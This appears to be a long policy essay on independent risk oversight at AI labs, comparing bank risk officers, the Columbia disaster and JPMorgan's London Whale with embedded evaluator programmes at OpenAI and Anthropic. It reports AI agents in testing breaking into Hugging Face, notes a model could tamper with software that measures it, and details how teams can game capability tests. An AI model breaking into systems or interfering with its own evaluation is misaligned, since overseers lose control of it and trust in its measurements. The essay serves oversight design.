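But careful firms may be more likely to choose strong risk officers. A cautious chief executive might avoid risky mortgages and also hire a respected risk officer, in which case the bank would have been safe without the officer. Conversely, a bank that plans to take big risks may hire a strong officer to manage them, which would make the officer look less useful than they are.

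Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant caution but not of a change in attitude. If a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year, the promotion can appear to have caused the cuts.

Better evidence would come from banks that had no choice about the strength of their risk function. If the OCC adopts its proposal, about 30 banks will no longer have to follow its guidelines, and researchers could compare those that weaken their risk function with those that don't. That comparison would still be imperfect, because the banks would decide for themselves whether to weaken it.

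The results also concern losses to a bank and its shareholders. If a released model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the lab, and a risk officer who is good at protecting shareholders might do little to protect them. The bank studies are some evidence that a powerful risk officer restrains a company, but they don't show how much safer the public would be.

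### Columbia and the programme that granted its own waivers

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report later that year concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

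Under NASA's design requirements, the space shuttle's external tank was not supposed to shed debris. Yet foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which investigators had usable images, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The shuttle programme could decide by itself whether to accept the foam loss because it controlled the technical requirements and the waivers from them. It was also responsible for the budget and the launch schedule.

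NASA's schedule was tight. It had promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of its booster rockets. Managers asked for an explanation, but they did not classify the event as an anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next flight. The deadline they eventually set for the explanation fell after two more launches, including Columbia's.

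While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get images of its damaged wing, but managers ended the effort. The chair of the mission's management team was also due to help oversee preparations for the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the argument for flying with foam loss proved wrong. The investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

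NASA had safety staff, but they depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. So the investigators recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would set the technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

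NASA accepted the recommendation and first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists known as technical warrant holders. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced this system with one that worked through the engineering organisations at its field centres, with separate lines of authority for safety and for health. Engineers who disagreed with a programme could appeal as far as the administrator.

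That June, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the space station, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

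One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he had received the objections in writing from people whose jobs did not depend on the shuttle programme, and he took public responsibility for rejecting them. In 2003, nobody of his rank received the engineers' concerns in that form.

An independent authority might not have saved Columbia. Many engineers had also grown used to foam loss, and specialists in a separate office could have made the same mistake. But to keep flying, the programme would have needed a waiver from people who gained nothing from launching on time.

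### Whom the limit-setter reports to

A limit-setter who reports to the chief executive hears about plans early and can often fix a problem before it becomes an argument. But the chief executive can also discourage an objection before anyone else hears it. Reporting to a board committee avoids this, though part-time directors may know little about the model in question.

The Basel Committee prefers that a bank's chief risk officer report directly to the board or its risk committee, and says the officer should be able to meet them without executives present. American bank rules require the officer to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018), the officer reports to the board or one of its committees, and only "administratively" to the chief executive.

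The Bahraini version seems the most suitable for an AI lab. The limit-setter needs to attend the chief executive's weekly meetings to learn which models are coming. But the board should control the limit-setter's appointment, pay and budget, and anything else that could be used as a reward or punishment. If the chief executive keeps those powers, a second reporting line does little to protect a limit-setter who uses it.

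The Basel Committee recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. It also recommends that the bank announce a dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. In India, banks will have to report a risk officer's appointment, removal or exit to the central bank within five working days, according to the accountancy site caalley. Both measures still let a board dismiss a risk officer but make it harder to do so quietly. An AI lab has no equivalent supervisor, so it would have to rely mostly on public disclosure.

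Caputo (2024) makes a more ambitious proposal in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. He starts from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which presidents might use to stimulate the economy before elections if it weren't independent. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct. It funds itself with interest on government securities, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget.

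Caputo would give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its testing staff similar protection. The board would ratify appointments, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for the work. Otherwise, he argues, the board depends on information from people the chief executive has chosen.

He concedes that these protections would slow decisions and use up resources. They could also protect a limit-setter who is bad at the job. A lab could reduce that danger by appointing limit-setters for a single fixed term of perhaps four years. The limit-setter would not have to worry about reappointment, and the lab could eventually choose someone better.

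The proposal also relies on a board that can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats. Caputo takes this as a sign that institutions alone may not be enough. If employees and investors can force out a board, they can presumably also force out a safety officer it protects.

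### Advice or a veto

The case for giving limit-setters a veto is that managers can ignore advice. A limit-setter with a veto also tends to hear about problems sooner, because the measured team has a reason to address them before asking for approval.

The case for having limit-setters only advise is that a person who makes risk decisions has to defend them afterwards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chief risk officer for AI companies on this basis. The officer would run the risk management process, with a central team to support and challenge senior managers. But those managers would be responsible for the risks and make the decisions. The board would oversee them, and internal auditors would report to the board's audit committee.

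Campos and colleagues rely more on limits fixed in advance, and the chief risk officer in their design isn't really a limit-setter. A company would decide how much risk is tolerable, preferably before the final training run, and work out which safeguards each level of capability requires. If it couldn't achieve those safeguards, it would have to pause development.

Such a rule can replace a veto when the measurement is clear. If the rule requires filters to block 99% of dangerous requests and a test shows that they block 90%, no one needs special authority to see that the model has failed. But if the filters block 99.2% in the test and the risk officer thinks real attackers would use harder requests, the proposal only lets her challenge the managers, who still make the decision. She therefore has the least power when the company most needs independent judgement.

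The Basel Committee describes chief risk officers who sit on the committee that approves large loans. Some banks let the officer veto loans but not approve them, which gives her power without making her responsible for every decision. An officer who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise it later. The same problem could arise at a lab if the head of safety signs a statement that a model is safe. If the safeguards were failing a month after launch, she would have to contradict herself to report it.

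Under India's revised framework, as caalley describes it, the risk officer has no vote on loans. Managers who want to take a risk against the officer's advice without adequate protections need approval from the next higher level of authority and must report the decision to the board or its risk committee. At most firms, this moves a dispute up one level of management, but at a lab where the chief executive already makes launch decisions, it would move the dispute to the board.

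For limits on catastrophic harm, it is probably best to let the limit-setter block a launch and to let only the board, not the chief executive, overrule her. She wouldn't certify that a model was safe. The company could appeal to the board, which would have to decide within a set time, such as two weeks, and the launch would stay blocked if it didn't. The appeal also deals with the excessive caution of a limit-setter who gains nothing from a launch.

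However, the more power a veto gives the post, the more a chief executive will care who holds it, and a timid officer with a veto may be less useful than an outspoken adviser. A strong veto therefore also needs the protections on appointment and removal.

### Budget, computing power and information

The Columbia investigators wanted NASA headquarters to fund the technical authority directly, and the Basel Committee wants the board to approve the chief risk officer's budget. Both arrangements make it harder for the measured team to weaken its critics by cutting their budgets. Caputo goes further and proposes a separate fund that would not depend on the company's growth.

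Limit-setters at an AI lab need computing power as well as money, because testing advanced models requires a lot of computation. A chief executive who wants a launch on time can delay a test without refusing it, by putting it behind a training run in the queue. If a thorough test needs 1,000 chips for one week and the limit-setter has access to only 200, the test will take five weeks. She must then choose between delaying the launch and running a weaker test.

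In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team's work over four years. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that amount. The team did research and had no control over launches, but a limit-setter given a similarly vague promise could also receive far less than it expected. A firmer commitment would specify how much computing power is available each month and give urgent safety tests priority over training.

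The limit-setter also needs to be able to get information without having to ask for it. Columbia's engineers had to persuade managers to obtain images that might have shown the managers were wrong. At a lab, the equivalent would be test logs, training records and reports of strange behaviour by models in use inside the company. The Basel Committee says a risk officer must have access to all necessary information. A lab could give the limit-setter's staff the same access to its systems as its researchers have, and record what the staff open to protect secrets.

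### Pay and equity

The Basel Committee recommends that a bank set the pay of risk staff independently of the business lines they oversee, and base it mainly on how well the staff achieve their own objectives. It also recommends that the board approve the chief risk officer's pay. American rules require the officer's pay and other incentives to be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. None of this requires low pay, and Ellul and Yerramilli count high pay for the risk officer relative to the chief executive as a sign of strong risk management.

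AI labs pay many employees partly in shares. This creates a conflict of interest if a successful launch raises the share price, because the people who decide whether to stop the launch would gain financially by allowing it.

In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, a limit-setter with no stake in a launch would refuse any risk above zero. Suppose she now holds $4 million in shares. A launch would raise their value by 5%, and an accident would make them worthless. She would gain $200,000 from a launch, but an accident would lose her $4.2 million in shares and the same $500,000 as before. Her break-even risk is therefore 200,000 ÷ 4,700,000, or about 4%, while the figure for everyone affected is 1%. She would still accept too much risk, despite what she could lose, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

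If the limit-setter held about $127,000 in shares, her break-even risk would be 1%. A small shareholding could therefore, in principle, correct her excessive caution without making her reckless. But nobody knows the real figures well enough to choose the right amount, which would also change with each launch. An appeal to the board is a more reliable way to correct excessive caution.

The simplest rule is to pay limit-setters well in cash and give them no new shares. Someone who transfers from another part of the lab could exchange their existing shares for cash or a broad investment fund. This would be expensive, and the lab might lose candidates who expect its value to rise a lot. If it has to offer shares, it could fix the number in advance and make the holder wait several years to sell them, as banks do with part of the pay of staff who take large risks. The delay gives problems time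 to appear, but it also means the limit-setter still has a financial interest in the lab's growth.

A limit-setter's contract should also let her keep what she has earned whatever she says about safety, as long as she protects genuine secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity (shares or similar rights already earned) of former employees who criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never done this, and it dropped the terms. Under terms like these, a limit-setter could lose years of pay by explaining publicly why she resigned.

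These rules need to cover the staff who write the threat models and review the tests, as well as the head of the office. Those staff also have shares, and they may influence the conclusion before it reaches the person with the veto. Anthropic's ban on financial interests for its outside reviewers could serve as a model.

### What a separate body loses

Moving limit-setters away from the builders has drawbacks. AI methods change quickly, so a specialist who hasn't trained a model for two years may no longer know where new models are likely to be weak. Researchers may also stop casually mentioning doubts or odd results to a colleague who could stop their projects.

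A separate office can also lose influence if it sees a model only when the launch date is near. Managers will then see every objection as an obstacle and learn to bring the office finished plans. NASA's safety staff lacked both independence and influence, because they relied on the shuttle programme for funding and did not have the means to challenge it on technical grounds.

The limit-setter needs engineers who can rerun a test, find a flaw in it and argue about the result with the people who built the model. The Basel Committee expects banks' risk staff to know markets and products and to be able and willing to challenge the business.

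Rotation can keep that knowledge current. According to the Basel Committee, some banks encourage or require staff to move between business lines and risk management, which helps each side understand the other and gives risk work more prestige. But risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. That rule doesn't cover the jobs they may want next. A researcher who spends a year in the risk office and hopes to return to her old team has a reason not to upset its leader. A lab could require her to wait a year before joining any team whose model she has judged, although fewer good researchers might then volunteer for the risk office.

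Another option is to put the limit-setter's engineers inside the research teams while the limit-setter decides their pay and promotion. They would hear about problems early and keep their skills up to date. But they would also make friends there and might come to see the model as their own, so they should move between teams and have no part in the final decision on a model they have worked on. The limit-setter would need enough engineers to cover several teams at once, and a lab that wants the most capable people on its next model may be reluctant to spare them.

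## Keeping the measured team from controlling the measurement

A limit-setter with a veto and a protected salary can still lose control of a limit if the measured team decides how to test the model. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, and a test turns that description into a score. Whoever chooses the test can therefore make the limit stricter or looser without changing its wording. A team with a launch date can loosen it without cheating, simply by preferring whichever of several defensible methods gives the lowest score.

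### One model, several scores

Suppose a lab requires stronger safeguards before it releases any model that completes at least 20% of a test of 100 hacking tasks. A new model gets one attempt at each task and completes 15. The launch team points out that this is below the limit and wants to go ahead with the release.

But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the hacking tasks the lab could have chosen, and another sample would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates this variation. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100, or about 3.6 percentage points. A limit-setter who wants to be 95% confident that the model's true success rate is below 20% adds 1.645 standard errors to the score, which gives an upper bound of 20.9%. That is over the limit.

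Both rules are reasonable, but they lead to different mistakes. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the launch team's rule clears the model nearly half the time. The limit-setter's rule rarely clears such a model, but more than half the time it stops one whose true rate is 15%. Using more tasks is the best way to reduce both mistakes. A score of 15% on 400 tasks has an upper bound of 17.9%, which satisfies the limit-setter's rule, so that rule gives the launch team a reason to want a larger test.

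The number of attempts makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the model gets ten attempts at each task and passes if any of them works. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%, so the model would score about 80%.

Real scores rise less than this because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on 10 of the tasks, a 20% chance on another 30 and no chance on the remaining 60. It still averages 15% with one attempt. With ten attempts, it solves nearly all of the first 10 and about 27 of the next 30, for a score of 37%. If it always solved the same 15 tasks and never the other 85, extra attempts would add nothing. Attempts at one task also tend to fail for the same reason, since a model that misreads the instructions once may well misread them again.

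The right number of attempts depends on which threat the limit is meant to address. A hacker can often attack a website many times and see immediately whether an attack worked. Someone who uses a model's instructions to grow a virus may be unable to tell which of ten answers is correct, and each failed experiment takes time and materials. The people who write the threat model should therefore choose the number of attempts before anyone knows how the model scores.

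### What to fix before the test

A lab needs to settle six other things in advance as well.

One way a team could control its own measurement is by choosing the test tasks. If a model solves 15 of 100 tasks, the launch team could lower its score from 15% to 5% by replacing 10 of the tasks it solves with 10 that it can't. The limit-setter can prevent this by drawing the tasks at random from a larger pool and keeping them secret until the test. The model's builders can still report a broken task, preferably before they see the results.

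Elicitation effort is harder to specify. As OpenAI has explained, a model's performance also depends on the "harness", the surrounding setup that affects how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 on making a program run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup, more than double its result with Anthropic's standard setup.

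A test plan should specify the tools, the computing budget and how long the model may reason about each task. For an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning setting to find an upper limit. It ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest setting because most people use the models that way. The highest setting suits a capability threshold. The lowest fairly reflects ordinary use but could miss a failure that occurs only when a model reasons for longer, so a lab needs different rules for the two kinds of test.

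The decision rule includes the level of confidence, as in the example, and what counts as a success. It also has to cover conflicting results. If a model passes an automated test but fails an expert's test, the team that wants to launch shouldn't decide which test was better.

Labs also have to choose which version of a model to test. A lab saves many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and until recently outsiders often tested only the last one, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final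 checkpoint to catch it in time. A lab should test at several stages and repeat a test if later training could have changed the result.

Testers also need a guaranteed amount of time, counted from the day they receive the right version and working tools. A shortened schedule can lower a score even if nobody decides to weaken the test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, or left out important details.

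Finally, someone must have the authority to discard a test run, because runs sometimes go wrong. A server may crash, or a model may accidentally find the answer in a file that should have been hidden. But if the launch team persuades the testers to discard just one of the 15 successes in the example, the score becomes 14 out of 99, the upper bound falls from 20.9% to 19.9%, and the model passes. The person who decides whether a run is valid should therefore see what went wrong without seeing whether the model succeeded. The lab should also keep every run and report the result with and without the discarded ones.

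The limit-setter should approve all of these choices in writing before the measured team sees any results. The plan may still need to change, for example if a researcher finds a better way to prompt the model halfway through the test. One solution is to let anyone add a method that raises the score, but require the limit-setter's agreement for any change that could lower it.

This does make the process stricter than the written limit, since people can keep adding effort until a model fails. A cap on total effort, based on what a realistic attacker could put in, would stop them from doing so indefinitely.

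The builders still have a large role, because they usually know best how to get good results from their model. But a builder who doesn't want a high score may stop trying too early. A lab could reduce this problem by asking a second group to get the highest score it can, and judging that group by how much it improves on the builders' score.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how much went wrong in 2012 when a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, helped to choose its own measure of risk.

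The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Its London staff also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One of the traders held such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale.

JPMorgan set a $95 million limit on the office's value at risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on 95% of trading days. The office exceeded that limit in January 2012. The portfolio also helped push the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for four days in a row, and senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million.

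The office was already preparing a new model for calculating value at risk. The mathematician who developed it reported to the head of the London trading team. Staff in the office believed the old model overstated the risk, and they pressed the bank's model reviewers to work quickly. The reviewers approved the new model at the end of January, and the office's measured risk fell by about half overnight, which ended the breach.

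JPMorgan used the new model to report an average value at risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. In May, it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

JPMorgan found in its own investigation that part of the difference came from a mistake. Staff ran the new model in spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One spreadsheet calculated the relative change in a rate by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. This error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

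The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The bank recorded more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. In late February, a different risk measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". By the end of 2012, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

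The traders also partly controlled how the bank measured their losses. They valued their own positions each day, and in January they began choosing more favourable prices within the market's range. By mid-March, according to one trader's spreadsheet, this had hidden $432 million of losses. JPMorgan later had to add $660 million of losses to its first-quarter results.

The new model was only one cause of the disaster. The office also broke limits unrelated to the model, and managers who ignored those breaches might have ignored another one. But value at risk was the measure that had reached senior managers, and by halving it, the new model removed a reason for them to look closely at the portfolio.

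The traders could also have been right that the old model was too cautious. JPMorgan had reviewers outside the trading unit to check such claims, so it had some formal separation. The bank could have tested the claim better by running both models side by side for a few months while still using the old one to determine whether the office was within its limit.

If the bank then preferred the new model, it should have considered changing the limit too. When a new measure gives half the reading for the same portfolio, an unchanged limit of $95 million allows roughly twice as much risk. AI labs face the same problem when they replace a test. If the same model scores 15% on the old hacking test and 8% on the new one, an unchanged 20% limit is much looser, and the limit-setter should decide whether it intends that.

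### Staff surveys and models as raters

JPMorgan had numbers to argue about, but AI labs sometimes run out of useful tests because a model can complete nearly every task in them. The labs then have to rely on someone's opinion, which the measured team can influence even more easily than numbers.

Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time set the AI research threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule out that it had reached the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed the model could replace such a researcher, even with three months of work on better tools. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold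 but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

The employees knew the work and had used the model, so their opinion is real evidence, but 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no one who disagreed if 17% of similar employees did (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Their estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

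The bigger problem is that employees who build Claude or own shares in Anthropic belong to the measured team. They may answer honestly and still find it hard to imagine that a model could replace them. A limit-setter could improve a survey like this by choosing the respondents, writing the questions and deciding in advance how many "yes" answers would cross the threshold. A better test would be to give the model a random sample of the tasks new researchers did last month, then have graders compare the results without knowing which came from the model.

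Anthropic's staff also used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix problems in the software that tested it, because they were short of time. Anthropic pointed out the risk that a misaligned model could affect the system that measures its abilities. There is no sign that this happened, but a lab can easily avoid the risk by using an older model for this work or by having people check every change the new model makes.

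In September 2026, Anthropic went further and used its own models as raters, as it noted in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The post included an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

People could not practically rate everything that a large research company does, whereas a model can apply the same instructions to thousands of records. But small errors in its ratings add up. If Claude led 10% of the work, and the model correctly identified 90% of those cases but also attributed 20% of the remaining work to Claude, the measured share would be 27% (9% plus 18%).

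The February result is some evidence against an error that large. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with 20% of other people's work would have reported about 20% in February, even if Claude had led nothing. This inference holds only if the rater and its instructions were the same in both months and the work was about as easy to classify. As people and models work together more closely, it may become harder to say who is leading.

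The direction of any bias is also unclear. A high figure makes Claude look like a better product, but a low one makes it easier to argue that Anthropic hasn't reached its automated research threshold. To guard against bias either way, a limit-setter could keep the same version of the rating model from month to month. People with no stake in the result could re-rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and Anthropic could publish how often they disagreed with the model.

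### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders can check a lab's measurements more credibly than its own staff or models can, but only if the lab doesn't control what they see. Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task and terms.

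Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), the team will study training incentives, detection, whether tests can provoke models into subverting their developers' control, and whether models do this when OpenAI uses them internally.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the Apollo team can study relevant code, data and training records, and query checkpoints from the middle of training. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

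METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the reinforcement learning run it will examine. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, the two have also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't yet settled what it will cover.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce staff will study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and any requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

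Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

Of the seven choices, the assessors mostly control the ones about methods, while OpenAI decides which models they study and for how long. This is still a big improvement on testing a finished model from outside. But an assessor who can do any experiment on one training run learns little about the others. If OpenAI chose the run partly because it expected few problems, good methods wouldn't correct for that choice.

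### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. The rule for what employees tell the team is stricter. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it hard to use an employee's account of a meeting that left no record.

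Transluce controls its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. However, Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise during internal use.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board would still receive it, because Transluce will give the committee a complete, unredacted version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, whose members oversee the chief executive. The restriction therefore matters most if the committee doesn't act on what it reads.

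### Restricted contact with staff

Most of the criticism has been about whom the assessors can talk to. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's team may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. In the hacking example, an engineer might know that the launch team discarded an inconvenient run. An assessor who saw only the final results would have no reason to ask about it. If the engineer wasn't on the approved list, she would have to reveal to her employer that she wanted to talk.

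OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. He and his former colleagues are in a dispute with OpenAI, and Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued the company. But Transluce, which agreed to the terms, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

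OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. This answers part of the criticism, because a researcher who already knows whom to ask can probably get an interview, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to raise a problem without telling the company.

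By December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. That would leave OpenAI's claims untested, even if the assessors did everything right. Apollo could at least disclose the problem because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

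In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. How much weight the findings carry matters most to a limit-setter, and OpenAI's pilot doesn't yet address it directly. A longer assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

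### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic announced its own programme a month earlier, on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

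Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can describe what kinds of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
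|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert alignment and control | Quality of alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
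| What the company can remove | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

The difference in what the assessors examine may matter as much as the difference in their access. METR can examine Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models, so it could notice if a team had chosen a weak test or discarded a run without good reason. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

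But METR is so far the only organisation with this level of access. Evaluators in the middle tier of Anthropic's programme receive less information and can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological safety, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic therefore keeps the most control over publication in biological safety, where an outside measurement could bear directly on one of its capability thresholds.

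Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that bank inspectors have larger teams and decades of experience to draw on. He expects that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and thinks Anthropic should add assessors as its models become more capable. Unlike bank inspectors, who have a legal right of access, METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

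Six people could still check a lot by picking a few capability tests at random each quarter, rerunning them from the original records and comparing the new scores with the company's. Anthropic's staff would then have to prepare every test as if METR might repeat it.

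## Controlling changes, exceptions and overrides

Even if a lab sets every detail of a test in advance, it can still release a model that fails by rewriting the limit, granting the model a waiver, or letting a superior override the limit-setter's finding. All three have proper uses, because people who write limits for a new technology will often get them wrong. But a lab needs a separate procedure for each, or it may change a rule permanently when it only needed a temporary exception.

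### A procedure for changing a limit

Anyone at the lab should be able to propose a change to a limit, including the measured team, which is often the first to notice that a limit makes no sense. The proposal should state what is wrong with the current limit, what evidence supports the change and when the lab obtained that evidence. It should also list every model in training or testing, with the result each would probably get under the current limit and the proposed one.

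The lab should then publish the old and new texts side by side, because a summary can leave out important changes. For example, replacing "meaningful help" with "decisive help" in a biology threshold changes only one word but may exempt every model the lab owns.

The limit-setter decides on proposed changes, and the board confirms any change that loosens a limit. The measured team can comment but has no vote. The procedure also has to cover changes to the assumptions behind a measurement, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, since changing an assumption can have the same effect as changing the limit.

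Tighter limits can take effect immediately, but looser ones should wait until they can no longer help a launch that is already expected. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing a model and revised a weapons threshold two weeks before publishing an assessment that used it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical. A 90-day waiting period would be longer than any of these intervals and would give outsiders time to object.

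The lab should judge a model already under test by the old limit, even if the new one takes effect before launch. Testing counts as starting when the lab first measures the relevant capability in any version of the model, because the team then has some idea of the final score. The lab can also report the result under the new limit, so that if a model fails the old limit and passes the new one, everyone can see that the launch would depend on the change.

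A badly written limit could hold up a harmless model for months. In that case, the team can ask for a waiver, which at least keeps the exception visible.

### Waivers and overrides

The measured team should request a waiver before it misses a requirement. It explains why it can't comply, what it will do instead to limit the risk, and when it will comply. The limit-setter then grants or refuses the request. Each waiver covers one model and one requirement and expires on a fixed date.

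A team that needs more time has to apply again, and it can't use the earlier waiver as evidence that the risk is acceptable. NASA's managers grew comfortable with foam loss partly because shuttles had survived it before. A lab that grants the same waiver three times should fix the problem or openly propose a different limit.

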